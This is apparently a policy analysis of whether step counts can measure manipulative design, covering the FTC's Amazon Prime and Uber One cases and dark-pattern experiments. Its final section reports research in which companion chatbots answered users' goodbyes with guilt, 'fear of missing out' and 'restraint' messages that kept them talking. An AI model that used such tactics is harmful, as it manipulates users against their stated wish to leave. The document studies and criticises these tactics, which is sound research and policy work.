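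The step count carried less weight once Amazon could present its own evidence. Both sides asked for a ruling without a trial, but the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025), dated 17 September, denied both requests on cancellation. Chun adopted Amazon's definition of "simple", "readily understood or performed", and decided that a reasonable jury could find for either side. The FTC could point to the misleading "End Membership" button and the three further confirmations. Amazon had studies suggesting that customers could find, understand and complete the process. It also offered at least four other ways to cancel, such as telephone and online chat, though the FTC had evidence that customers rarely used them.

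Amazon also argued that customers would find its cancellation process familiar because it resembled those of other subscription services. Chun accepted this as evidence that a jury could consider, although long cancellation processes may be familiar only because they are common.

The FTC won one point outright. The statute requires a company to disclose the terms of a subscription before it obtains the customer's billing information, and screenshots showed that Amazon obtained the billing information first. Checking the order of two screens takes no more judgement than counting clicks, but the statute specifies the order and doesn't set a number of clicks.

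Amazon also argued that nobody could know what "simple" required. Chun rejected the argument because a law regulating business is unconstitutionally vague only if it sets no standard at all. At least under this statute, an agency can therefore enforce a qualitative rule without first setting a numerical limit.

Amazon settled eight days after the ruling, so no judge or jury decided whether Iliad was simple. Under the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025), it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, with $1.5 billion for customers and $1 billion as a civil penalty. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, apart from a few points specified in the order. *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements* (Smith, 2025) quotes the company's statement that it and its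 executives "have always followed the law".

The settlement sets no maximum number of clicks and does not require cancelling to be as quick as joining. Cancelling must not be "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming", and customers must be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join. The terms for signing up are more precise, and some govern wording. Amazon must provide a clear way to decline, and the order gives "no thanks, I don't want free shipping" as an example of wording the decline button cannot use. This effectively bans one form of confirmshaming, which a step count would not detect.

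The order does use counts to decide who gets refunds. People who joined through one of the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period received automatic payments of up to $51. Those who had started to cancel online but failed to finish could submit a claim if they had used no more than ten. These thresholds roughly identify people who probably did not want the subscription, based on what they did after signing up rather than on the design of the screens.

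### What the internal documents added

Much of the FTC's evidence about what Amazon knew came from Amazon's own staff. In one document they acknowledged that "customers sign up without knowing they did", and in another they called unintentional enrolment "an unspoken cancer". The FTC also quoted a memo in which Amazon rejected a clearer sign-up process because of the "shock" it would give the business.

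Most of these documents are about joining, but one about cancelling stated that the goal of Iliad was to improve Amazon's ability to "retain members who attempt to cancel". A 2019 memorandum reported that customers who tried to cancel had struggled with how, where and when to do it. The memorandum is more damaging, because a company can want to keep its customers without wanting to confuse them. In Amazon's favour, several employees testified that only a small number of customers joined by accident, and the company had set up a team to reduce shoppers' frustrations.

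How much the documents mattered depended on the legal question. In 2024 Chun let the cancellation claim proceed because of the screens themselves, and he did not need to decide whether Amazon's data on customers' understanding was relevant to whether its disclosures were clear. In 2025 he listed the retention goal alongside the misleading button and the repeated confirmations. He held that a jury could find against Amazon on this evidence, but that it was not strong enough for him to rule for the FTC without a jury.

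The documents were close to decisive for the executives, because their liability depended partly on what they knew, which a step count could not have established. An individual is personally liable for a company's violation only if they took part in it or could control it, and also knew about the problem, were recklessly indifferent to it or deliberately avoided learning of it. Two executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, had received repeated reports about customers' problems with Prime, and Chun ruled that no reasonable jury could clear them if Amazon itself was liable. He left the case of a third executive, Russell Grandinetti, to the jury because there was evidence that Grandinetti had been less involved.

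Records of customers' behaviour may be better evidence about Iliad than either the clicks or the memos. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington noted evidence that many people who began to cancel and did not finish used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days. People who failed to cancel had also not clicked a button to keep their membership, and might simply have gone to another page. If the offers had persuaded them that Prime was worth having, more of them would probably have used it. Vice reported, citing documents obtained by Insider, that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad. This comparison bears on whether the design changed what people did, though it cannot rule out other causes.

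Enforcers may have fewer internal documents to draw on in future cases. When a program manager raised concerns in an email to a large group, an Amazon vice president replied that "it's not appropriate to have this conversation over email", according to the FTC. Companies that have studied this case have good reason to give their staff the same advice, but an inspector can still count the screens by trying to cancel a subscription.

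### Uber One and the worst case

Uber One is a subscription that gives discounts on rides and food deliveries. When it announced its lawsuit against Uber in April 2025, the FTC (2025) alleged that customers trying to cancel could face as many as 23 screens and 32 actions. These figures describe the worst case, though most news reports of such a case will repeat the highest figure.

The FTC's *First Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment*, which 21 states joined in December 2025, alleges that cancelling ordinarily took at least 12 actions on at least seven screens, the first three of which did not mention cancellation. The higher figures applied during the 48 hours before a billing date, when Uber allegedly removed the option to cancel from its app. They assume that the customer guesses the right path and goes through a loop of screens only once.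 After those steps, the customer still had to contact customer service.

The same complaint describes several ways to join. Someone who saw a pop-up could join in two taps, "Claim offer" and then "Try for free", while someone who started from the app's home page needed four. The table compares these routes with Amazon's. It uses the FTC's allegations, except that the second row is inferred from the FTC's description of Iliad and the figures for Amazon's redesigned process come from MediaPost.

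| Service and route | Steps to join | Steps to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Prime on a computer, from the home page, before the 2023 redesign | 1 or 2 clicks | 6 clicks |
| The same process, counted after the click on "End Membership" | 1 or 2 clicks | 3 clicks |
| Prime on a phone, before the redesign | 1 or 2 clicks | 8 clicks |
| Prime on a computer, after the redesign | 1 or 2 clicks | 5 clicks |
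| Prime on a phone, after the redesign | 1 or 2 clicks | 6 clicks |
| Uber One, more than 48 hours before billing | 2 to 4 taps | At least 12 actions |
| Uber One, within 48 hours of billing | 2 to 4 taps | Up to 32 actions, then customer service |

The FTC's counts don't show that leaving Uber One was twice as hard as leaving Prime, because the agency counted clicks in one case and "actions" in the other. An action could plausibly include something like giving a reason for leaving. The counts are more useful for comparing two paths within the same service.

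Uber responded by citing how long cancelling takes. Its spokesperson told the ABA Journal that customers can now cancel in the app at any time and that this takes most people 20 seconds or less. Both sides could be right, since someone who knows the steps can make 12 taps in 20 seconds. But the 20-second figure presumably covers only people who succeeded in cancelling. It would leave out those who gave up partway, the people a law against obstruction most needs to protect.

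In April 2026, Judge Jon Tigar of the US District Court for the Northern District of California partly granted and partly denied Uber's request for partial dismissal (*Order on Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). ITIF's *The FTC's Weak Case Against Uber One Could Cost Consumers*, a critical analysis from a technology policy think tank, reports that he allowed the claims under the 2010 subscription law to proceed. He permanently dismissed a separate claim that Uber's promise of a "$0 Delivery Fee" was deceptive. Like Chun's 2024 order, the decision accepts the agency's allegations as true for now, so it does not confirm any of the step counts.

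The more unusual part of the ruling concerns Uber's promise that customers could "cancel anytime". According to *FTC mostly succeeds in avoiding dismissal of claims against Uber* (Tushnet, 2026), the FTC alleged that Uber billed trial customers before their trials ended and kept charging some people after telling them they had cancelled. Uber also set its deadline at 48 hours before a billing date without saying what time that date began. Under this theory, the exit is judged against the company's own advertising, so a subscription that was equally tedious to join and to leave could still break the law if the company had promised an easy exit.

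The FTC also cites an internal Uber test in which 85% of paying customers who wanted to cancel would not have stayed even for $1. If that is accurate, most people who reached the retention offers had already made up their minds, and the extra screens did little to help them decide. Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Uber to hand over numerous internal documents, after the FTC complained of receiving only 72. At a later hearing, a magistrate judge said that Uber "has been in nonstop violation" of an April deadline for producing data, according to Law360's *Judge Pans Uber's 'Nonstop' Discovery Violation In FTC Fight*.

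The FTC's *Second Amended Complaint*, filed in May 2026, keeps the allegation of at least 12 actions and seven screens. *Attorney General Schwalb Joins Lawsuit Against Uber Over Deceptive Subscription Practices*, from the D.C. Attorney General's office, gives February 2027 as the trial date. If the case gets that far, a jury may have to decide how long a cancellation process can be and still count as simple, which Amazon's settlement left open.

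### Complaints about AI companions

Advocacy groups have raised similar concerns about chatbots with the FTC, but these have little to do with the number of steps. In January 2025 the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the agency to investigate Replika, an app that provides an AI friend or romantic partner. They alleged that its maker, Luka, used deceptive marketing aimed at vulnerable people and encouraged users to depend emotionally on the chatbot, for example through intimate messages early in the relationship.

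In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups filed a complaint about Meta's chatbots and Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots with invented personalities. The groups alleged that some bots posed as licensed therapists and promised confidentiality that the companies' terms did not provide. This is a conventional deception claim, and an investigator can test it by asking a bot whether it has a licence. The Replika complaint is harder to test because it concerns the effect of many messages, each of which might be harmless by itself.

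Anyone can send the FTC a complaint like these, and a complaint proves nothing about the company. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including Character.AI's developer but not Luka, to supply information about their companion chatbots, but the order was for a study and did not accuse them of anything. Italy's data protection authority went further and fined Luka €5 million in 2025, though for privacy violations rather than manipulation. It found that Luka had processed personal data without a proper legal basis and failed to check users' ages.

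The closest precedent for a chatbot that argues with departing customers may be a 2021 ruling against MyLife, described in Chun's 2024 order. MyLife's customers could cancel only by phone, and when they reached an agent, they had to listen to a six-part sales script meant to change their minds. The court held that no reasonable person could call this simple. A companion app that made subscribers cancel through its chatbot, and had the bot work through a similar script, could break the same law. But the law concerns stopping recurring charges, so it would not help someone with a free account who only wanted to end the conversation.

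## How closely do clicks and steps track manipulation?

Experiments have measured how much less often people choose an option when it takes more steps. But some of them found equally large effects from wording, layout and hidden terms, which don't have to add any steps.

### Unwanted offers

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested manipulative designs on large samples of American adults. Participants spent the first ten minutes of a fifteen-minute session giving information about themselves (Strahilevitz, 2022, slides for California's privacy regulator). They then received an offer of identity-theft protection. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers took no payments and explained the experiment afterwards (University of Chicago Law School, *Dark Patterns*).

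When the offer had plain buttons for accepting and declining, about 11% of people accepted. The mild version recommended accepting and replaced the decline button with one for "other options", which led to further screens. About 26% accepted. The aggressive version also made people sit through pages about identity theft before they could refuse, and 42% accepted. By the reasoning behind Luguri and Strahilevitz's proposed doubling threshold, the mild design caused more than half of the acceptances in its group, and the aggressive design nearly three-quarters.

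Both versions made refusing take longer, but they also used loaded wording, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the extra steps. A second experiment tested techniques separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Emotionally loaded wording and claims about what other people had chosen worked moderately well, while messages urging people to act at once had no detectable effect. Of the three strongest techniques, only obstruction necessarily adds steps. A designer can hide a price in small print or word a question confusingly without adding any clicks.

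Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild version than well-educated ones. Only the aggressive version provoked a strong backlash, which matters for enforcement because agencies often learn about a design from complaints. A company that adds only a little friction may more than double its sales while drawing few complaints.

Some people who accept an offer in an experiment may have wanted the product, though, so acceptance alone is weak evidence of manipulation. Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues avoided this problem in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* by giving participants a goal. They built privacy settings for a video-streaming website and asked participants to protect their privacy as much as possible. Obstruction, preselected options and confusing or distracting designs still led many of them to give up information.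 Because the participants knew their goal, these results are better evidence of manipulation than a higher acceptance rate alone.

### Cookie banners

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) tested something much closer to a pure difference in steps. Forty people in the United States installed a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the websites they visited in everyday browsing. Some pop-ups had both "accept all" and "reject all" on the first page, and others had only "accept all". Removing "reject all" from the first page raised the probability of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. For pop-ups that blocked the page, the 95% confidence interval was 15 to 29 points.

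Participants could refuse from a later page, but 93% of all interactions never went past the first one. This suggests that the effect of an extra step depends on where it comes in the sequence. Moving an option from the first page to the second may matter a great deal, while moving it from the fifth to the sixth may matter very little because hardly anyone gets that far.

The design would almost certainly pass the doubling test, despite its large effect. An increase of 22 percentage points doubles the acceptance rate only if no more than 22% accepted to begin with, and participants accepted 55% of the pop-ups across the whole study. Yet 25 of the 40 participants said afterwards that their answers did not fully match their preferences, and they most often gave the interface's design as the reason.

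The study also found that participants were 20 percentage points less likely to click "accept all" when the first page listed the companies that would receive data than when it had only the general buttons. This effect was about the same size as the previous one, but a step count would miss it because accepting took one click either way.

The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and many came from the mailing list of a computer science department. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) raises two further problems with such experiments. Years of banners that offered no real choice have trained people to click "accept", and participants may share data freely because they trust researchers to protect it.

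*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), first published in 2021, found that preselection, visual emphasis and obstruction had little effect on people's choices. Most participants agreed to every request regardless of the design, possibly out of habit. When the researchers reversed the designs to favour privacy, obstruction and preselection did change people's choices. Participants in the first experiment felt more in control when refusing was harder, so asking people whether they feel manipulated is not a reliable substitute for measuring what they do.

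Larger experiments also suggest that layout matters. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, describes research with more than 80,000 users that found relatively strong effects from highlighting an option, preselecting it, and placing the notice in the lower left of the screen, even though a notice's position doesn't change the number of steps.

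### Cancelling a newspaper

For subscriptions, researchers have mostly measured the steps customers must take, not how those steps affect them. For *Staying at the Roach Motel* (2023), Sheil, Acar and colleagues posed as customers from Germany, the Netherlands, Britain, Texas and California. In January and February 2023 they took out 67 subscriptions to 34 news sites and then cancelled them. The table gives the averages for customers subscribing to sites in their own country.

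| Customer | Clicks to subscribe | Clicks to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| German | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Dutch | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| British | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Texan | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Californian | 3.5 | 5.7 |

Cancelling took more clicks than subscribing in every location, but the average gap was only between one and two and a half clicks. The gap is small partly because the researchers counted only clicks that led to the next page or task, not those for choosing survey answers from menus. The averages also omit subscriptions that customers had to cancel by phone, since a phone call has no click count, so a newspaper could improve its country's average by ending online cancellation.

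The German figure is surprising because German law already required a cancellation button followed by a single confirmation. Only three of the eight German sites met that standard. The differences between countries may still be partly due to regulation, but Sheil and colleagues caution that market conditions could also explain them.

Many European consumers report difficulty cancelling digital subscriptions. *Are you sure you want to leave us?* (2024), a report by the Swedish Consumers' Association (Sveriges Konsumenter), cites a survey from the European Commission's 2024 Digital Fairness Fitness Check, a review of how well EU consumer law works online. In the survey, 52% of Swedish consumers had experienced such difficulties, compared with between 33% and 43% in the other countries surveyed.

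The law firm Freshfields reports a higher figure from the same review, with 69% of consumers finding it technically difficult to cancel and 55% meeting obstacles that they thought companies had created deliberately. The 69% almost certainly comes from a different question or different respondents, since no country in the survey exceeded 52%. The review used several sources, including a public consultation, whose participants volunteer and may have had worse experiences than most. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)258* (2024) describe a supporting survey of 10,000 people, which is a better basis for estimating how common the problem is.

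Freshfields adds that a customer finding a process difficult does not show that the process breaks the law. That is fair, especially as these figures don't show how many steps the customers faced. They show widespread frustration with cancelling, but not how much of it a limit on steps would remove.

### Equal counts, different screens

Cancelling either the Washington Post or the Financial Times took six clicks in the study of news sites, but only the Financial Times had a screen that could turn an attempt to leave into a longer commitment. The screen showed departing customers a yearly subscription, already selected, with a button labelled "Confirm change". Clicking that button bought the yearly plan, and the button that actually cancelled was at the bottom of the page. The Post had a compulsory survey and a discount offer, but it made its "Continue to cancel" button more prominent than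 the button for staying.

The Daily Wire required four clicks, fewer than the American average, but customers also had to answer three questions and type "CONFIRM". A click count doesn't measure the effort of thinking and typing.

Reading can take much longer than either. Nouwens and colleagues found that, on sites that described the outside companies receiving visitors' data, the descriptions averaged almost 8,000 words, or about 32 minutes at a normal reading speed. Someone could accept or refuse without reading any of it, so the number of clicks would be the same whether or not the choice was informed.

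Visual prominence can be measured. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* uses software to estimate which parts of real websites' cookie banners draw the eye. This method is more repeatable than an inspector's own impression of a bright button. But it doesn't establish how much emphasis is too much, and some emphasis is helpful, as on the Washington Post's cancellation screen.

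Shaming language and false claims add even less to the count. The German news service The Pioneer emailed a customer to argue that cancelling was a mistake, but the customer had already cancelled, so the email added no clicks. A false warning that a discount will never return takes no more clicks to dismiss than a true one. Sveriges Konsumenter found deceptive design in all 20 of the digital services it tried to cancel in 2024, and illustrated five kinds: added steps, dead ends, visual interference, emotional appeals and trick wording. A step count directly measures added steps, but a dead end may not produce a count at all because the inspector never finishes cancelling.

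A count of steps also doesn't show that the same step can be much harder for some people than for others. Sheil and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which people with mental health problems were three times more likely to avoid cancelling if they had to do it by phone. For customers with impaired hearing, a three-minute call may be impossible.

### Time, errors and giving up

Completion time includes some of this missing effort, such as typing, reading and waiting on hold. It would distinguish the three-minute phone calls in the newspaper study from the Dutch call that lasted more than ten minutes. But the result depends on whose time the researchers measure, as with Uber's 20-second figure. A fair test would recruit people new to the process and report how many failed and how long the rest took.

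Researchers can also give participants a task and count how many end up with the wrong result. On the Financial Times's screen, for example, they could measure how many people who set out to cancel bought a yearly plan instead. This error rate would reveal a misleading button that a step count would miss. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of AI agents and people, uses a similar method, with a set task and a definition of success for each of 16 dark patterns. Because everyone in such a test knows what they are trying to do, it would miss a design that works by changing people's minds.

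Abandonment, the share of people who start a process but do not finish it, is the measure closest to the harm that friction can cause. If each screen loses a share *q* of the people who reach it, a process with *k* screens loses 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k* of those who began. With six screens that each lose 5%, about 26% never finish. A single confusing screen that loses 26% does the same damage in one step instead of six. A step count gives every screen equal weight, whereas records of where people leave would show which screen is responsible.

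However, some people abandon a cancellation because a discount persuaded them to stay. Records of later use can help identify these people, as in the Amazon case, but outside researchers can rarely get such records.

Sludge audits try to combine these measures. Cass Sunstein has urged governments and companies to audit their own procedures this way. An auditor follows a process from start to finish, records the time, paperwork and waiting involved, and judges whether each burden is justified by its benefits. An audit can therefore justify keeping a step, which a simple count cannot. But two auditors with identical measurements may disagree about how much a fraud check is worth, and a company auditing itself has a reason to judge its own procedures leniently.

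Putting a value on time at least makes burdens comparable. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) reports the Commission's estimate, from its impact assessment for the Digital Fairness Act, that the Act's measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That estimate covers far more than subscriptions, and it depends on assumptions about behaviour that an inspector counting clicks does not need to make.

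One inspector can count the steps in a few minutes without recruiting anyone or asking the company for records. This makes step counts a sensible way to choose which services to investigate, as long as a service is not automatically cleared because its count is low.

### Short routes that mislead and long ones that protect

Suppose a fitness app lets users start a free trial with one tap and cancel it with one tap. After a week the trial becomes a €90 yearly subscription, which the app mentions only in pale text at the foot of the screen. The app satisfies a rule that cancelling take no more steps than joining, and it would also satisfy a three-click limit, but neither rule helps customers who do not know they have a subscription to cancel.

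Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* reports that, according to the Fitness Check, free trials often turn into paid subscriptions without clear consent. Freshfields cites figures from the review in which 29% of consumers said this often happened to them without their knowing it would, and 44% said they had unintentionally paid for extra months because they didn't know about an automatic renewal.

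Spending records support the same conclusion. Sheil and colleagues describe a study in which Einav and coauthors examined payments for ten subscriptions, using card data from 23 million accounts. Customers were more likely to cancel in months when they received a replacement card. A new card doesn't shorten the cancellation process, but it presumably interrupted the automatic payment, so customers had to act to stay subscribed, and some realised they no longer wanted to. If so, inattention was keeping people subscribed regardless of how many steps it took to leave.

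How much a customer can lose also depends on the contract. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, recommends regulating subscriptions according to risk, with rules that could differ by product type and renewal length. A hidden yearly renewal can cost a customer much more than a hidden monthly one, even if the sign-up steps are identical.

Some designs that could protect people would also fail a symmetry rule that applied to every choice. A bank could make a customer who is sending a large sum to a new recipient read a fraud warning, answer two questions and wait until the next day, while letting them abandon the payment with one tap. This design would fail the rule, even though the delay might save a customer who was following a scammer's instructions over the phone.

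Shops could use similar pauses against impulse buying, although the evidence on such protections is mixed. *Dark patterns in online shopping* describes two experiments with hypothetical purchases. In the first, every dark pattern tested made people more inclined to buy on impulse. The second tested three protective interventions against four of the patterns. In comparisons between groups, some interventions worked better than others, and their effects varied by pattern.

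California's privacy rule limits friction only on the path to the more private option, so it does not prohibit helpful friction. This works because the legislature has already decided which option to protect, but for many choices nobody can decide that in advance. A confirmation screen, for example, protects people who clicked "cancel" by mistake and mildly irritates everyone else. Sheil and colleagues accept that some friction of this kind is reasonable.

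Later behaviour can also show whether protective friction worked. If most customers who abandon a bank transfer at the warning never try to send the money again, the warning probably helped them, though some might have given up on a legitimate payment out of frustration. The test can still distinguish two processes with the same number of steps.

### What a count is good evidence of

A step count is good evidence that one option is harder to carry out than another, if the inspector counts both routes within the same service and from comparable starting points. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* calls such a difference asymmetry. Based on the banner experiment, a gap of even one click will probably change some people's choices, especially if it takes an option off the first page. The count cannot show how many choices changed or whether those people were worse off. It also misses asymmetries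 created by making people feel guilty about an option or by giving one option more emphasis.

An inspector trying to count steps can also detect a restrictive design by finding that there is no route to count. Repeating the count with different accounts can reveal disparate treatment. In 2023, for example, a Californian could cancel a Wall Street Journal subscription online in five clicks, while a Texan had to call.

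The number of clicks or steps is weak evidence of information hiding. If a price first appears three screens into a process, many people will probably never see it, but a company can hide a price equally well in small print on the first screen. The count is no evidence of covert or deceptive design. To detect those, an inspector has to examine the screen's content and what people understand from it.

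## Can the effort of leaving a chatbot be counted?

Leaving is the part of a conversation most like cancelling a subscription. The user has a clear aim, the company may earn more if they stay, and it is often clear when they start trying to leave. But anyone can close a chat window with one tap, so any extra effort comes from what the chatbot writes after the user says goodbye.

### Goodbyes in six companion apps

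*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reports a preliminary study of three apps in which nearly a quarter of users sent a farewell message before leaving. Users were more likely to do so after longer conversations. A measure that starts from a goodbye would therefore miss most departures.

In the main audit, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user in 200 short conversations with each of six companion apps. After the app had replied four times, GPT-4o sent a goodbye from a preset list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers collected the app's response. The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", although the user was simulated.

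Two of the researchers then checked the 1,200 replies for six manipulative tactics. The most common was *premature exit*, which makes users feel they are leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). *Emotional neglect* implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot ("I exist solely for you, remember?"). *Pressure to respond* pushes the user to answer a question. *Fear of missing out* offers a reward for staying, such as a secret or a selfie. In *restraint*, the chatbot writes as if the user could not leave without its permission, for example by describing itself grabbing their arm. In the sixth tactic, the chatbot continues as if the user had not said goodbye.

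PolyBuzz used at least one of these tactics in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth, Flourish, a mental health and wellbeing app, used none of them, and including it would lower the average to about 31%. The differences between apps may partly reflect the characters chosen. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a possessive character may plead with users because its creator wrote it that way.

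The coders agreed almost perfectly, with reliability scores between 0.91 and 1 (complete agreement) for every app. This is encouraging for a regulator who needs repeatable results. But the coders had developed the categories from the same replies, and every conversation contained a clear goodbye. Inspectors working with real conversations would probably agree less often.

### The effect of a single reply

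The researchers next tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then choose one of three preset goodbyes. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages from the audit, assigned at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. Every group had the same "End Conversation" button and confirmation screen, so leaving always took two clicks.

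| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Premature exit | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
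| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not in the experiment | Not in the experiment |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.)

A step count would give all six groups the same score, yet people stayed about six times as long after the most effective reply as after the neutral one. The paper's headline figure, a 14-fold increase in engagement, refers to the number of messages and starts from a very low base. The most effective reply kept people 82 seconds longer on average, which is not much for one conversation, though regular users may say goodbye every day. The participants also said goodbye because the experiment told them to, so some may have been in no hurry to leave.

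People who kept writing often still meant to leave. The researchers read a sample of 250 conversations in which participants had answered a manipulative reply. About 75% restated that they were leaving, and 43% responded politely, often to avoid offending the chatbot. Some objected, and one answered the restraint message with "Are you threatening me?" A company measuring engagement would count all of these messages as further use.

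Participants also rated how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed longer and wrote more after the fear-of-missing-out message. Anger helped explain why they wrote more after each of the five manipulative replies, but not how long they stayed, which fits with short, irritated answers. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. The result for guilt is weak evidence about established relationships, because participants had talked with the chatbot for only 15 minutes.

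In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 adults, the fear-of-missing-out message was as effective after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The message made people more curious but did not make them expect to enjoy the conversation more, so it is hard to argue that users wanted the extra time. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), the announcement of a talk by De Freitas, reports a newer finding that curiosity does less to keep people in a conversation when they perceive an intent to manipulate them.

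In the last experiment, 1,137 adults read a goodbye exchange from a fictional app. Messages that used emotional neglect or restraint made them much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The fear-of-missing-out message had neither effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. Fear of missing out, the tactic that works best, would therefore probably draw few complaints, like the mild dark patterns in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment.

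### Counting a goodbye

These findings suggest three things to count. The first is *turns to release*, the number of messages the chatbot sends after a clear goodbye, up to and including one that accepts the goodbye without giving the user another reason to stay. An immediate "Goodnight, sleep well" scores one. The second is *new hooks*, the reasons to stay that the chatbot introduces after the goodbye, such as a question, a secret or a plea. The third is *appeals after refusal*, the messages that urge the user to stay when they have already turned down such a request.

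Suppose a user named Maya tells her companion chatbot that she should probably sleep soon. The chatbot asks what she hopes to dream about. Maya writes "Going to bed now, goodnight!" and the chatbot replies that it has a secret to tell her first. She answers that it can wait until tomorrow because she has to go. The chatbot says it will be lonely all night. When Maya says goodnight again, it wishes her sweet dreams and mentions that it has taken a selfie for her. She closes the app.

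If "Going to bed now" counts as Maya's goodbye, the chatbot lets her go in its third message, after two hooks. It first offers her a secret, and when she turns that down, it mentions its loneliness, which makes the second hook an appeal after refusal. But another coder might count Maya's earlier remark that she should sleep soon as the start of her leaving, or count the selfie as another hook.

| Where the goodbye begins | How the coder treats the selfie | Turns to release | New hooks | Appeals after refusal |
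|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Going to bed now" | As a friendly remark | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| "Going to bed now" | As a hook | Never released | 3 | 2 |
| "Should probably sleep soon" | As a friendly remark | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| "Should probably sleep soon" | As a hook | Never released | 4 | 3 |

This conversation would pass a limit of three turns on the first count and fail it on the other three. A rule against any appeal after a refusal would give the same result on all four counts, so disagreement about the exact start matters much less for such a rule than for a turn limit.

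Some goodbyes are harder to identify. "Be right back" means a pause, and a user who says goodbye and then asks a new question has arguably withdrawn the goodbye. People also write fiction with chatbots. If a user's character tries to leave a tavern and another character grabs his arm, the reply looks like an attempt to keep the user in the conversation, even though the user is not trying to end it. Counting only explicit statements such as "I'm leaving now" would avoid most of these disputes, but it would miss people who, to avoid seeming rude, only hint that they want to leave.

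The user's behaviour also affects the result. If Maya had closed the app after the chatbot mentioned its secret, the count would have been one hook and no appeals after refusal. A fair comparison between apps would need test users who follow the same script, including what they write when the chatbot asks them to stay. The count also ends when the user leaves, so it would exclude a notification sent an hour later saying that the companion misses them.

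### Warmth and persistence

One objection is that a warm farewell is ordinary conversation. People often take several turns to say goodbye, and a friend who asks "Leaving already?" is usually just being friendly. People who choose a companion app presumably want some of that warmth, and a chatbot that answered every goodbye with a curt confirmation would serve them worse.

The objection weakens the audit's headline figure. Premature exit, the mildest tactic, appeared in 128 of the 374 manipulative replies. Without that category, at least 246 of the five apps' 1,000 replies would still count as manipulative, or about 25% instead of 37%.

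A rule can limit persistence without limiting warmth if it counts only the appeals a chatbot makes after the user has refused one. "I'll miss you, sleep well" would pass because it is affectionate but lets the user go at once. A single "Leaving already?" would also pass, because the user has not yet said no. After a refusal, a considerate friend would stop asking. An inspector wouldn't have to decide whether the chatbot's affection is excessive or insincere.

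Counting appeals after refusal could, however, miss the most effective tactic in the experiment, in which the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell the user. Participants who kept writing typically asked what it was, so they had not refused anything. Counting new hooks would catch this tactic, but it would also catch a travel assistant that tells a departing user their train has changed platforms. Separating the two requires judging what the message says and whether it helps the user.

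A user who writes "goodbye forever" to a chatbot may be thinking of suicide. A message about a crisis line would then be protective friction, and any rule requiring chatbots to let users leave without friction would need an exception for it.

### What the companion laws require

The earliest American laws for companion chatbots had few rules about leaving. SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* act (2025), requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The act sets no rule for how a chatbot responds to a goodbye. An earlier version, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging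 more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals.

New York also passed its law in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* groups it with California's as a first-generation law, concerned mainly with telling people they are talking to AI and with basic safety protocols. New York requires reminders every three hours during long conversations, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

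Oregon, Washington and Connecticut went further in 2026, with laws that restrict how AI companions may respond when minors try to end a conversation, reduce their use or delete their account. The laws take effect on 1 January 2027. They describe nearly the same conduct but define the violation differently.

The Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* comes closest to a design test. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent "unsolicited messages of simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment" after a minor signals a wish to leave. An inspector can look for much of this in the chatbot's reply, although the clause also covers other attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy.

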